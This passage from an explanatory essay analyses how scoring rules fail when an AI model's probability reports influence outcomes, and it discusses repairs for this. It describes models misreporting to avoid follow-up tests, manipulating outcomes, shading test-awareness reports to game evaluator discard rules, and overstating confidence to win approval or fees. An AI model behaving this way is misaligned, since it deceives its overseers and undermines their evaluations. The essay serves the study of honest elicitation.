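| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the model does best by ruling out something that happens a fifth of the time.

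If the actual chance depends linearly on the report q, with slope b, and the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, then the actual chance minus the best report equals b(½ − q). The best reports are therefore too extreme when b is positive, meaning that a higher report raises the chance, and too moderate when b is negative. Ordinary overconfidence also makes reports too extreme, so an evaluator needs an experiment to distinguish it from this effect. She can sometimes give the monitoring program a random number in place of the model's report. If tests become more common as that number rises, the report affects the truth, and the slope estimates b.

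In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that changing the scoring rule doesn't generally solve the problem. For every strictly proper rule, they construct a case whose only self-consistent report is not the best one. Under mild assumptions about how reports affect outcomes, a self-consistent report strictly between the extremes is almost never the best one. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best report and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10 under the Brier score.

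Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no question, an evaluator who knows a limit on how strongly reports affect the truth can choose a proper rule that makes the error as small as she likes. But such a rule penalises the same misreport exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might learn to be accurate only where the penalties are large. With three or more outcomes, as in a question about which year it is, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

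Even an honest forecaster may have a choice of reports when the report affects the outcome. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Probabilities of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that each would be correct if the AI published it. Their expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score doesn't favor a probable rescue over a probable collapse.

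### What training finds

In the follow-up test example, the report a model learns depends on how the developer trains it. Suppose she collects labels produced under the current report and treats them as fixed while she adjusts the model. The slope of the Brier penalty is then 2[q − f(q)], which is zero at 0.267. If she keeps collecting new labels and adjusting the model as the report changes, the report settles at this self-consistent value. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to self-consistent reports under suitable conditions.

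Reinforcement learning instead compares the rewards of different reports after their effects have occurred. A report of 0.15 leads to fewer tests than a report of 0.267 and earns a higher average reward, so training favours 0.15. The two kinds of training have the same best report when the labels are fixed, but here their best reports differ.

Fixed labels are not a complete safeguard against manipulation. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on historical data might learn to seek a good score in general, and then influence outcomes once it can. Selecting the best-scoring model from several candidates could also favour manipulation, even if no single training step did.

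### Beliefs that alter the facts

The same problem arises for beliefs that nobody reports. The philosopher Hilary Greaves considered people whose credence in a claim affects whether the claim is true, and asked which credences they should have if they care only about accuracy.

In one case, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Any credence he adopts is therefore self-consistent, meaning that it matches the resulting chance. His expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q), which is lowest when he is certain of success or certain of failure. In another case, Alice's insecure boss promotes her with probability 1 − q, where q is her credence that she will get the promotion. Her expected penalty is (1 − q)³ + q³, which is lowest at one half. This is also the only self-consistent credence, so someone whose credence affects the outcome can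 sometimes minimize the expected penalty by reporting honestly.

In the hardest case, Emily can make her other beliefs more accurate by adopting one false belief. She can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − q/2, where q is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain the first child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. If she becomes certain no child is there, all ten will come out.

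*Accuracy and the Imps*, a reply to Greaves, measures Emily's inaccuracy by the average Brier penalty over all the propositions. If she believes that the first child, whom she can see, exists, her penalty is 0 for that child and 0.25 for each of the others, for an average of 0.23. If she denies that the first child exists, her penalty for that child is 1, but she can then predict the rest perfectly, for an average of 0.09. The log score rules out a credence of exactly 0 by giving it an infinite penalty, but a credence of 0.1 still has an expected total penalty of about 4.3, compared with 6.9 for a credence of 1.

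Most people would say Emily should believe there is a child in front of her. Greaves found that a version of causal decision theory handles most of her cases well, but that no theory she considered gives the intuitive answer in cases like this one.

An evaluator could create the same incentive by adding up the scores for several questions. Suppose a model gets routine follow-up questions if it denies being in a test and difficult ones if it suspects a test. A false first answer may then lower the total penalty. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the later questions before she reads the first answer.

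A reporter may also change the facts through its actions. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) discusses people who take a test and then earn money for accurate beliefs about their performance. Someone asked about his improvement between the two halves might do badly in the first half on purpose. For some questions, a large enough reward for the test itself removes this incentive. A model that predicts the length of its own answer could similarly adjust the answer to fit its prediction.

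### Repairs for influential reports

One fix is to ask a separate question for each way the conversation could continue. In the follow-up example, the evaluator asks how likely a test is if the program flags the conversation, and how likely it is if the program doesn't. The correct answers are 0.7 and 0.2, whatever the model reports. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that such questions have a correct answer when the condition accounts for all of the report's influence.

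However, the forecaster may try to influence which condition comes about. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. A decision maker takes whichever has the higher reported chance. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives that action a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The false forecast is never scored because nobody observes what the first action would have done.

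This is selective scoring again, and inverse weighting can correct it. The decision maker takes every action with a known, non-zero probability and divides the penalty by the probability of the action taken. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) uses this method to pay traders who forecast the results of different actions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must then sometimes take an action she expects to be worse.

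Hudson avoids this drawback by using two or more forecasters. Each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Moving the decision maker towards a predictable action makes the task easier for all of them, so no forecaster gains an advantage. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In a toy experiment, training on this score prevented manipulation. When models had already learned to manipulate, it removed the behaviour faster than simply taking away the incentive did.

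A method from Boeken and colleagues suits language models particularly well, because evaluators can send the same input many times. Suppose n contexts receive the same report q, and the proposition is true in a fraction h of them. In place of the ordinary Brier penalty, the evaluator uses

(h − q)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in h, like the correction used when estimating a probability from repeated yes-or-no answers. With it, the expected penalty is exactly [f(q) − q]², which is lowest when the report is self-consistent. The penalty requires at least two contexts, and using more reduces the noise.

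The table applies four methods to the question about follow-up tests. The last column gives the actual chance of a test if the monitoring program reads the report.

| Method | Best report | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on every report | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Log score on every report | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Brier score only on reports hidden from the program | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Estimated squared gap between report and frequency | 0.27 | 0.27 |

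The first two rows show that strictly proper rules can disagree about the best report once the report has an influence. The other two rows give useful answers to different questions. An evaluator should hide some reports from the program to learn how common tests would be without it, and should score the gap to get a number that is accurate when the program reads it. If several reports are self-consistent, neither method stops a model from preferring one to another.

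Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model of yes-or-no predictions with audits.

### Risk aversion and payment by lottery

People may also misreport because they dislike risk. Suppose an evaluator pays $1 minus the Brier penalty to someone with a credence of 0.8. An honest report earns $0.96 if the proposition is true and $0.36 if it is false. If the person values money by its square root, so that each extra cent matters less than the last, their best report is about 0.74, which earns $0.93 or $0.46. They give up $0.03 in the likely case to gain $0.10 in the unlikely one.

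The binarized scoring rule removes this effect by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui have the experimenter draw a random number and award the prize if the penalty is smaller than that number. With the Brier penalty and a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a person who reports 0.8 has a 96% chance of winning if the proposition is true and a 36% chance if it is false. If their credence is 0.8, their overall chance is 84%, which is higher than any other report would give them. There are only two outcomes, so anyone who prefers winning should maximise the chance of it, however much they dislike risk.

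This argument assumes that people combine the two chances correctly. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this assumption on students. The students saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the probability that the experimenter had selected the red one. They then reported this probability for a chance to win $8. Everyone knew that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but only some saw how each report affected their chances for each urn. The table shows how often students reported a different probability from the one they had been told.

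| Information about the payoffs | All probabilities | Probability of 0.5 | Other probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning shown | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Chances shown, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Chances not shown | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% |

Seeing the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Among people who saw the chances, 54% of false reports about probabilities other than 0.5 were between the true value and one half, and 33% were between the true value and the nearer extreme. Risk attitudes didn't predict who misreported. The calculator reduced false reports, which suggests that some people had trouble combining the chances, but the rate stayed above that of the group without payoff information.

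The incentive to report exactly is also weak. Someone who believes 0.8 but reports 0.7 lowers their overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, but raises their chance of winning if the less likely outcome occurs from 36% to 51%. Danz and colleagues showed another group only the pairs of chances, without asking for a belief. Most failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance, so the wording of the belief question can't be the whole explanation.

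The bias was large enough to change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition and again found that men were more overconfident than women, but only when they didn't show the payoffs. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses their data and confirms the pull towards one half. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a later comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which methods with theoretically correct incentives didn't always produce better data than simply asking.

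Language models have behaved differently, although the experiments are not close replications. Announcing the Brier score in the prompt had little effect on two of the three models that Yamin and colleagues tested, but the announcement did not include a payoff table like the students'. In the audit experiment, where models did see the payoff of each report, they chose the best one almost every time. Showing payoffs may therefore be safer with models than with people if the rule is proper, and more dangerous if it isn't. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, a fictional currency improved accuracy only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

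Payment by lottery has little use in reinforcement learning, because replacing a reward of 1 minus the penalty with a random reward of 0 or 1 adds noise without changing the average.

### A stake in the listener's reaction

A lottery doesn't help if the reporter cares about what the listener does next. Suppose a model gains wq when it reports q, perhaps because users give more work to a confident assistant. Its expected penalty minus this gain is

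(q − p)² + p(1 − p) − wq,

which is lowest at q = p + w/2, or at 1 if that is larger. With a credence of 0.8 and w = 0.2, the best report is 0.9. If the evaluator pays by lottery and the prize is worth V to the reporter, the shift is w/(2V). A more valuable prize reduces the shift but doesn't remove it, because the lottery changes only how the reporter is paid for accuracy.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for an agent that needs approval to act on its own. Many overseers would approve any action if the agent's reported confidence reached some threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, an agent with a credence of 0.8 adds 0.01 to its expected Brier penalty by reporting 0.9, so it should exaggerate if approval is worth more than that. In the data, reports would bunch at the threshold and be too high on average. Experiments with three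 families of open-weight models supported the paper's predictions.

Small exaggerations are hard to detect, because a shift half as large takes about four times as many cases to find. At a true frequency of 0.8, the 95% margin of error is 0.05 with about 250 cases and 0.01 with about 6,100.

For a self-locating question, the model's stake might come from how the evaluator uses the answer. Suppose she discards every test in which the model gives a probability above 0.5 that it is being tested. A model that benefits from having its good behaviour counted then has an incentive to report just under 0.5 when its credence is a little higher. Reinforcement learning has made some models more sensitive to what they believe the grader rewards, so the evaluator should check for this by varying only the discard rule in the input. An honest report shouldn't change with the rule, unless the rule is itself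 evidence of a test.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, studied a language model that had an incentive to overstate its confidence and no scoring rule to penalize it for doing so. The model earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task, whether or not it succeeded. The researchers told the model its true chance of success, so a false report couldn't come from a mistaken estimate. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to judge its own accuracy.

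A user who understands the incentive can only partly correct for it. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reports eliminated 68% of the benefit of delegating tasks, and that 71% of that loss came from information the reports no longer contained. If a model reports "high" for both easy and difficult tasks, the user can't tell them apart by adjusting the reports.

The game also gives the model an incentive to understate its confidence. The user sees the model's result only if she gives it the task, so a model that expects to fail can protect its reputation by discouraging her. This combines selective scoring with an outside stake, which weighting the observed results won't remove. Lovén and colleagues suggest a more direct solution, which is to separate the roles so that the model reporting the probability gains nothing from the decision that follows.
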